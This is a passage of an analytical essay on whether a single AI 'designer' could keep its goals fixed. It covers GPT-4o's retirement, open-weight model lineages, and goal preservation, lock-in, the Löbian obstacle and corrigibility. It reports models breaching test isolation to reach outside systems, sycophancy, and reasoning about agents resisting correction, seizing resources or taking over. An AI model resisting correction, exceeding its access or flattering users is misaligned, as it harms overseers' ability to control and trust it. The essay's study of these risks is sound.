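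### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) noted at the time that there was no transition period. GPT-5 flattered users less and, in the view of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, did better in most ways. But many users wanted GPT-4o back, and the next day Altman promised to restore it for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Within a week it was available again to all paying users. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's traits mattered to people.

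GPT-4o's return was temporary. In September, ChatGPT began to send some emotional or sensitive conversations to other models even when the user had chosen GPT-4o (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13. Software developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose versions there on January 14, 2027.

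Being liked did give GPT-4o a longer life, though not a much longer one. Wu counts 641 days between its release and its retirement from ChatGPT, the last 190 of them after GPT-5 had replaced it as the default. Without the protests, those 190 days would probably not have happened. Yet popularity does not explain how long other models lasted:

- GPT-5, the intended replacement, left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o.
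- GPT-5.1 lasted only about four months.
- OpenAI also restored o3, a reasoning model, in August 2025, although the loudest complaints were about GPT-4o. It scheduled o3's retirement for August 2026, six months after GPT-4o's, while describing its usage as limited.

The 0.1% figure is also a doubtful measure of how much people liked GPT-4o. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that petitioners objected that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5. A designer that retires the models its users neglect also decides which models they see first, which can affect which ones they use.

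VentureBeat reported a more troubling interpretation of the protests, that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to users' preferences that people resisted its retirement on its behalf. Training for approval could produce this effect without any plan by the model. But this is only part of the explanation. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users were attached to GPT-4o as a companion, while others had built it into their work. The sudden loss of choice turned individual complaints into a protest movement.

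The traits GPT-4o passed on matter more for selection than its extra six months of availability. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it retired GPT-4o once those improvements were in place. OpenAI removed the model but copied part of what people liked about it. Some users also tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described just before the retirement in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

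Developers can also retire a model without deleting it. 量子位 reports that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them, and when Claude Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep writing, the company gave it a blog. Paying users can still talk to it. A single designer could keep old versions just as easily.

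### Rival firms and human judgement

Competition influenced many of these choices. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then Altman had announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again.

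A designer with no rivals would not lose customers by releasing a less flattering model, so it might never have given users' approval so much weight. But competition also helped correct that mistake, because OpenAI had reason to fear that angry users would leave. Nobody can separate these two effects using one company's history, and they could well be different for a designer with no customers.

OpenAI's managers also had a standard besides the scores, because the company's written rules already discouraged sycophancy. Once complaints came in, people recognised the flattery as a fault. An AI designer that judged its successors by the same signals it had used to train them might conclude that the launch had succeeded.

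Two withdrawn updates and one reversed removal are too few cases to estimate how often central control fails. They are also unlikely to be typical, because flattery is easy to notice in a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. A fault that users did not notice, or that they enjoyed, would have left no such record.

### Models that anyone can copy

Some of GPT-4o's supporters eventually stopped asking for access and instead asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded. If it agreed, GPT-4o would become an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, alter and pass on.

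*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face, a website where people share them, to draw family trees. A model's children are mostly *finetunes*, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose, or compressed versions that run on cheaper computers. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model had eighteen children, but only two of them had children of their own.

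All three of Lewontin's conditions seem to hold. The models vary, some leave far more descendants than others, and members of a family resemble one another more than models picked at random. People still make each copy, so the population is domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's terms, but it has thousands of breeders and nobody in charge.

Laufer and colleagues found that models with the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which is unlike the pattern in most organisms. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If a model has ten recorded traits and each child changes one at random, each child differs from the parent in one trait, while two siblings usually differ from each other in two. Siblings end up more alike when different people make the same changes to the same parent.

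Several traits change in a consistent direction:

- **Licences.** About 15% of finetunes have a different licence from their parent. The changes tend to replace a company's restrictive terms with more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original licence.
- **Languages.** Base models often support many languages, but their descendants tend to list only a few, usually including English.
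- **Documentation.** A child's description is about half as long as its parent's on average, and roughly 30% of derived models have descriptions with wording that indicates automatic generation.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressures from the models' environment, such as demand for English, are driving the changes. But the changes could also be transmission bias, caused by the habits and software of the people who adapt the models. The study measured labels and descriptions, not behaviour, so it cannot show whether the models became less safe or less honest.

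Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms, but descendants of Gemma often carry licences without them, so the rule has not given Google central control over their copying. OpenAI has much more control over its closed models. Customers have been able to fine-tune some of them, but only on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned versions when it shuts down the original model. From January 2027, customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform. The developer of a closed model can therefore end the model and all its fine-tuned versions with one decision, whereas withdrawing an open model does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

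### Leaks during tests

A model whose weights are kept secret can still affect outside systems while it is running. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models involved included an early checkpoint and an internal research model, so a variant can do harm before anyone has decided whether to release it. Anthropic had not learned from its pre-release checks that its models might behave this badly.

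These leaks did not create an evolving population. In each run, a single copy of a model was working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the task. A model would have to copy itself outside before selection could begin there.

It is less reassuring that Anthropic took seven months to find one of the leaks. The leak happened in January 2026, and the company identified it only in August. Its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, had missed it. The delay mattered little because the model had stopped when its test ended, but a system that could copy itself would have time for many generations in seven months.

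## What would keep the designer's own goals fixed

Outsiders can correct AI developers. When OpenAI released a model that flattered people, users complained, and they could have switched to a rival. A unified designer has no rivals and may not have to listen to anyone. Its tests, records and limits on copying would work only as long as it maintained them.

Nobody supervises an animal's cells either, yet the controls on their growth are very old. They have lasted because animals compete with one another.

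### How competition between animals maintains their controls

*Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selection among cells from selection among whole animals. Selection among cells favours those that multiply fastest, including cancer cells. But cancer cells are hardly ever passed to an animal's offspring, so only selection among animals affects how well their descendants resist cancer. An animal whose controls on cancer fail when it is young leaves few offspring, so those weak controls die out.

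Selection has to keep removing mutations that disable these controls. Suppose a mutation disables one of the controls in one of every 100,000 newborns, and animals that carry it leave 10% fewer offspring. Once about one animal in 10,000 carries the mutation, selection removes it as fast as it arises. If carriers left as many offspring as other animals, about 63% of animals would have lost the control after 100,000 generations.

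Selection can also strengthen the controls when an animal needs more of them. In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) cite an example from the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Humans have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, so if every cell had the same risk of becoming cancerous each year, people would get 30,000 times as many cancers in a lifetime. The actual difference is far smaller. This puzzle is called *Peto's paradox*, and the usual explanation is that large and long-lived animals have evolved better defences.

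Elephants are the best-known case. The gene TP53 makes damaged cells destroy themselves. According to *Peto's Paradox*, humans have one copy of the gene, with a version from each parent, and people with one defective version have a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%. The African elephant has 20 copies. *TP53 copy number expansion* dates the increase to when the elephant's ancestors grew large, and finds that the extra copies make elephant cells quicker to destroy themselves after DNA damage.

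The improvement need not be large. Whales have about 1,000 times as many cells as people, but *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a mutation rate two to three times lower would be enough to lower a whale's cancer risk to a human's. A cell needs several mutations to become cancerous. If it needs six, dividing the mutation rate by three divides the chance of getting all six by 3⁶, or 729. A designer could gain as much from a series of modest checks if the checks failed independently and a fault had to pass all of them.

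Biologists disagree about how strong the paradox is. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. Compton and colleagues replied that Peto had asked why the increase isn't enormous, and a modest increase leaves that question open. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) made the same objection. Both sides accept that defences against cancer improved as some animals evolved larger bodies. Butler and colleagues estimate that the Asian elephant has about as much cancer as one would expect in an animal a tenth of its size.

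In their reply, Compton and colleagues expect that when a lineage shrinks, it keeps the strong defences of its larger ancestors for a while before those defences fade. A designer that developed careful checks while it had rivals might likewise keep them for some time after the rivals were gone.

Defences also weaken with age. Laconi, Marongiu and DeGregori (2020), in *Cancer as a disease of old age*, report that 90% of cancers in the United States occur in people over 50, and that only 1.7% of cancer deaths occur before 40. Accumulated damage is part of the reason, but they argue that selection is too. Keeping tissue healthy takes resources. Mice with a more active system for recycling worn-out cell parts, for example, live longer but have to eat more to maintain their weight. Most of our ancestors died of something else before old age, so putting more resources into late protection would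 have gained them little. Laplane and colleagues warn against overstating this argument, because parents and grandparents go on helping the young, and 5.9% of American women and 3.5% of men develop cancer before 50.

Natural selection does little to preserve the safeguards of a designer without rivals, just as it does little to preserve an animal's health past the age of reproduction. If the designer drops a check to save computing power, no better-run designer will take its place. Unlike natural selection, the designer can look ahead and maintain a safeguard against a disaster that has never happened. But it will do so only while it wants to, so the upkeep of its controls depends on its goals staying the same.

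### Why an agent would protect its goals

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most capable agents will try to keep their goals. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would resist, because its future self would destroy what it now values. Bostrom made the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the tendency *goal-content integrity*. It has four steps:

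1. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now.
2. A successor with different goals would pursue those goals instead.
3. That would usually achieve less of what the agent wants now.
4. So the agent has a reason to prevent such changes, whatever its goals are.

This would give a unified designer a reason to keep its goals fixed even without rivals. Omohundro allowed that an agent might want to change its goals if they refer to its own goals, if storing them uses a lot of resources, or if the change would make a threat more credible. The last exception would hardly arise without rivals, though it could matter within a coalition.

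The argument also assumes that the agent looks at the future in a particular way. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites a formal study from 2016, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, of agents that can rewrite their own goals. The results depend on how the agent values what happens after a rewrite:

| How the agent values the future | What happens to its goal |
|---|---|
| By whichever goal it will have then | It adopts one that is easy to satisfy |
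| By its present goal, but without foreseeing that a new goal would change its actions | It may change the goal by accident |
| By its present goal, with that effect taken into account | It keeps the goal |

Only the last kind of agent behaves as Omohundro and Bostrom expect. A designer that cared about its own score, whatever the score measured, would be closer to the first kind.

Even an agent of the last kind may accept small changes. If a successor would be twice as capable but would spend 1% of its effort on something the designer doesn't care about, the designer has good reason to build it. After 100 replacements on the same terms, only about 37% of the lineage's effort would still serve the original goal. The first designer might still approve, because that 37% would achieve much more than its own full effort could, unless the other 63% went into something it would hate.

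A designer that wants to preserve its goal must also be able to store it without errors, apply it correctly when its understanding of the world changes, and tell whether a successor shares it.

### Storing goals without errors

Storing the goals is the easiest of these. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Lock-in means that a feature of the world becomes practically impossible to change. Human institutions drift because their members die and new members interpret the rules differently. Software need not die, and error correction can keep it identical.

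The simplest method is a majority vote among stored copies of the goals. Suppose the designer keeps three copies, and each bit (a 0 or a 1) has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. The vote goes wrong only if the same bit flips in at least two copies. There are three possible pairs of copies, so the chance for any given bit is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion.

Goals might take up a lot of space, especially if the designer has no separate list of them and has to store its whole mind. A terabyte contains eight trillion bits, so with three copies about 24 bits would still go wrong in each round. With five copies, the same bit would have to fail in at least three of them, and the designer could expect one wrong bit in about 12,500 rounds. Each extra pair of copies makes errors far rarer and takes little extra storage.

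This assumes that errors in different copies are independent. If a fault flips the same bit in every copy one time in ten million, perhaps because of a bug in the program that compares them, adding copies won't help. That fault would be over 30,000 times as common as the errors that get past a vote of three. The designer would therefore do better to store its copies on different kinds of hardware, and check them with programs it wrote separately, than to add a thousand more copies of the same kind.

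An animal has no comparable safeguard, because no cell keeps a perfect record of the animal's genome at birth. So the designer can resist random damage better than an animal can. But error correction only protects a pattern of bits, and the designer also has to preserve what the pattern means.

### When a goal no longer fits the world

Suppose the designer's goal is to keep people alive, and its first model of the world simply treats everyone as either alive or dead. A later model describes cells, chemical reactions and perhaps minds that run on computers, and contains nothing called "alive". The stored goal may be unchanged, but the designer can't act on it until it decides what "alive" corresponds to in the new model.

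Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states in its model of the world, and a crisis occurs when the agent replaces the ontology in which it defined its goal. De Blanc proposed that the agent translate its goal into the new ontology. The agent compares how the old and new models respond to the same actions and matches their states so that the predictions agree as closely as possible. It then gives each new state the value of the old states that match it.

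This works well if the new model is a finer version of the old one, but less well if the old model never had to make a distinction that now matters. For most of history, someone whose heart had stopped was dead, and people didn't need to decide whether death was defined by the heart or the brain. When doctors learned to restart hearts, the old meaning of "dead" didn't determine which one counted. An advanced designer might face thousands of such choices, and small shifts in each could add up to goals far from its original ones.

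An essay in the magazine Palladium uses this problem to argue that no value system can stay fixed, because a successful value changes the world and so undermines the assumptions that gave it meaning. For example, Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but its success has made the idea ambiguous. The essay's conclusion is too strong, since some goals, such as "keep this file identical", depend much less on changing concepts and would survive most discoveries in physics. But people would want a designer to have richer goals than that, and the richer a goal is, the more often the designer would have to reinterpret it.

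A designer could reduce the risk by translating in small steps and keeping old versions of itself to consult about each step. It could also refuse to act where several reasonable translations disagree. For example, if one translation counts a stored brain as a living person and another doesn't, the designer can keep the brain safe. Without competitors, it would lose little by waiting.

### Whether a designer can trust its successor

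The designer must also judge a successor that will think of things it cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property *tiles* if an agent that has it passes it on to its successor, like a pattern that repeats across a floor.

They considered a designer that takes an action only if a formal theory T proves the action safe. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The designer wants to build a successor that follows the same safety rule.

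1. The designer knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. It can't check those actions one by one, because it doesn't know what a more capable successor will do.
3. It therefore needs a general principle, that whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. By *Löb's theorem*, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T also proves φ itself.
5. So if T proved the principle for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

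The *Löbian obstacle* is that a designer with a sound theory cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is trustworthy.

To prove Löb's theorem, suppose T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". There is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. If T proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify its own proofs, and so it proves φ. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Together with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, so it also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

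The designer could instead build a successor that uses a weaker theory, which T can prove reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker theory for its own successor. If the designer started with ten theories, each able to prove the next one reliable, and used the strongest itself, there would be no theory left after nine replacements.

#### Partial answers

Nobody builds AI systems that act only on proof, and people rely on their own arithmetic without proving themselves reliable. So the obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, but a designer might manage with less. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with a construction that requires an agent to trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period.

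Even a small risk that goals change at each replacement accumulates over a long lineage. If each designer is 99.9% likely to choose a successor that keeps its goals, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 replacements is about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require each designer to be about 99.999% likely to choose such a successor. A designer without rivals has no need to hurry, so it could replace itself rarely and would then need much less accuracy each time.

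*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not want to modify that self, given the chance. An agent can fail this test even if it has no doubt about its goals. In one example, a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss, and an agent following a standard decision theory would refuse. Before the flip, that agent would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

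Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless* agents, which do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Their first result covers an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in one go. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the agent's reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

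Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no real agent could plan for everything in one calculation, and because the earlier self never has to trust a later one whose choices it can't predict. Their second result covers a more realistic agent that decides one case at a time, but such an agent can choose badly. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will choose red, although two greens would pay twice as much. To prove their result, Demski and colleagues had to assume that such traps never occur, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

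Both results also allow goals to change by accident. An agent that does not strictly prefer to change itself may still be indifferent to changing, and the proofs assume that every modification works exactly as intended. Real replacements of a complex AI system would rarely be that predictable.

The designer could avoid some of these difficulties by considering only changes that it knows how to check, though it would miss some improvements. Rice's theorem, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* relates to self-modification, doesn't rule this out. It shows only that no program can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property.

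The alternative is to test successors rather than prove anything about them. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the change is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it but uses coding tests, because such proofs are impractical to find. Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle but brings back evaluator error, including the kind of cheating that the tests failed to catch.

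### Whether many copies stay one agent

If the designer consists of many copies, rather than a single agent that replaces itself, it also has to stay unified while it works. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how *emulations*, detailed software copies of human brains, might do this, but the method would suit any software. It starts with a saved copy of one emulation that has shown its loyalty in thorough psychological tests and staged situations. Every worker is a copy of that saved state. After a short period, the worker consents to its deletion and a fresh copy takes over.

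The saved state is like a germline, and the workers are like body cells, whose changes are not passed on. Shulman imagined billions of such copies working as soldiers, officials and police, with perhaps one for every other resident. He pointed out that they could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

Frequent resets leave a copy less time to work. A copy that needs two days to learn its job works for eight days if the designer resets it every ten, but for only one if the designer resets it every three. Shulman suggested saving a new state after the copy has learned what it needs, then copying that state. He also suggested training thousands or millions of copies in different ways and using the best as the template for the next generation. Both methods make the workers more useful, but they also let what the copies learn change the template. Choosing the best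 performer is another tournament, with the same risk of selecting for whatever the test overrates.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a large mind keeps its values in a small part that can be copied separately. If parts of the mind adapt to different tasks, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Making every copy from a single template would also limit innovation, because the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson noted that teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that agreement gets harder with size.

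The comparison with nations is weak evidence about software, since no government can replace its officials with copies of one trusted person. The point about separating values from skills is stronger, because teaching a copy a job can change more than its skills, as it did in the models trained to write insecure code. A designer could keep a separate template for every job, but then it would have many germlines to compare.

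Shared values are also not enough for coordination, as Hanson remarked. The agent with the two buttons has the same goal both times and can still end up with half the money. Copies of a designer could fail the same way if each acted on a wrong guess about what the others were doing. Communication would usually solve this if the copies trusted one another's messages.

#### Factions without an enemy

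The Palladium essay goes further than Hanson and concludes that any singleton would eventually break up. Its argument is roughly this:

- A large agent has to divide its work among parts, and sometimes has to try out rival strategies on a large scale to see which is better.
- Each part then competes for space and resources, even if all of them agree on the ultimate goal.
- People and institutions stay united mainly when they face resistance from outside.
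- A singleton faces none, so its parts turn their ambitions on one another, and the conflict destroys any values that do not help them win.

Hendrycks's worry about delegated tasks resembles the second step. If the essay is right, selection would return because the designer would no longer be one agent. Its parts would vary, compete and copy themselves with nobody in charge.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is based on human examples. A department defends its budget partly because its staff have careers to protect and can't go back to the state of mind they had on their first day. A designer could dissolve a department after each project, restart the staff from a template and inspect their thinking. A temporary group of copies may lack the permanent interest in growing that an army has when it competes with the navy for funds. The essay answers that a dictator who watches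 everything closely enough will end up with the chaos in its own head. That may limit how much a designer can supervise, but the essay doesn't estimate where the limit lies.

The essay also cites the Löbian obstacle and related theorems as a sign that unity is mathematically impossible. These theorems show that an agent can't completely prove its own reliability, but it can be reliable without such a proof. For example, a majority vote of three copies works even though no copy can prove that it is right.

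#### Machines with worn-out parts

According to another argument, even a perfectly unified designer is a population of parts. Its chips, sensors and factories wear out, so it has to keep making new ones. These differ slightly, and some variants will last longer or be reproduced more often. Some will spread unless all of an enormous number of variants have exactly zero advantage. No controller can track them all, because their effects depend on how they interact with the rest of the world. Over time the designer would come to favour whatever helps its parts persist, including conditions that people could not survive.

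Of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, heredity is the one a single designer is most likely to remove. If a chip lasts unusually long but the designer builds its replacement from the original blueprint, the replacement does not inherit the advantage. Inheritance could return through the tools, though. For example, a machine that is slightly out of adjustment might make parts that put other machines out of adjustment in the same way.

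Selection can also be slow even when the advantage is above zero. Breeders estimate the change per generation by multiplying how much the selected parents differ from the average by the share of that difference their offspring inherit. Suppose the parts that get reproduced differ from the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, and new parts inherit 1% of this difference through the tools. The average then moves by a thousandth of a standard deviation per generation. If parts last five years, moving by one standard deviation takes 5,000 years, and the designer could undo the change at any time by recalibrating its tools against a stored standard.

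People who make this argument have suggested it would take hundreds of years at most, but they have not calculated a rate. Their argument is stronger for errors that can't be checked against a blueprint. A flipped bit is easy to recognise, but a slow change in how the whole system affects the world might not look like an error to anyone, including the designer.

### Where the designer's goals came from

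Anything that keeps the designer's goals fixed will also preserve bad goals, so the goals it has when it gains control matter a great deal. It may gain control only after a period of competition, and Shulman warned that competition between emulations could produce "quite inhuman values" before they managed to unite. Competitors might have to adopt a change that made emulations more productive but risked altering the emulations' values, just to avoid falling behind.

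The length of that period makes a large difference. Suppose 1% of AI systems have a disposition to seize resources whenever they can, and that this gives them 5% more copies per generation than the others. If a generation lasts a month, they make up about 2.6% of the population after 20 generations, or less than two years, and 57% after 100 generations, or a little over eight years. A designer would probably not have the disposition if it took over after 20 generations, but probably would if it took over after 100.

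Even a short contest favours some traits over others, because the system left without rivals is the one that was best at getting rid of them or persuading them to join. It could have won because people trusted it, in which case the contest favoured trustworthiness, or at least the appearance of it. It could also have won by being quicker to take risks or break agreements. Afterwards it would have strong reason to protect the traits that brought it to power.

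Competition between companies already affects what AI systems are like, as when OpenAI worried that its safer model was not connecting with users. Shulman advised shaping the first emulations carefully through selection, testing and training, and letting those form the singleton. Whoever shapes them would need to be ahead of less careful rivals or have an agreement with them.

People could also try to build a designer that lets them correct it, which AI researchers call *corrigibility*. Demski and colleagues describe this as a kind of trust the AI has in people, so that it does not want to interfere when they change it or switch it off. But if Omohundro and Bostrom are right that agents protect their goals, the designer would have a reason to resist correction. It could be both stable and corrigible only if it also preserved its willingness to be corrected. It would then have to pass that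 willingness on to every successor, which raises the problem of trust again.

### One point of failure or many competitors

Shulman saw that uniting the emulations would increase the danger of a singleton permanently imposing objectionable values, but reduce the risk that unrestrained competition would gradually remove everything people value.

As a rough illustration, suppose any designer has a 10% chance of ending up with disastrous goals. With ten independent designers, the chance that at least one goes wrong rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten do falls to one in ten billion. Ten designers are therefore much safer than one if nine good ones can contain a bad one, but far more dangerous if a single bad one can destroy or outgrow the others.

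The ten designers would not really be independent. Competition pushes all of them in the same direction, so if a trait helps one win, the others will tend to acquire it or be replaced by the designer that has it. That makes the case for many designers weaker than the calculation implies. But copies of a unified designer are even less independent, because they share any fault in their template.

Relying on a single designer also makes every restraint on its successors depend on its survival. Laplane and colleagues mention *Formica* ants, whose workers reproduce more when their colony loses its queen. This may benefit the ants, because it gives a doomed colony some last offspring. If a single designer broke down, its successors might likewise start copying themselves, and by then they could be extremely capable.

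Shulman described how two powers that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, and regular resets would keep the inspectors from changing their loyalties or taking secrets back to their own side. A unified designer could do something similar by giving a veto over its own replacement to several guardians that it had built differently and trained on different data. The guardians would have to be independent enough to notice a fault that the designer shared with its other copies, and the designer would have to be unable to overrule them. It would then no longer decide alone which successor to build, so whether it was still a unified designer would be partly a matter of definition.
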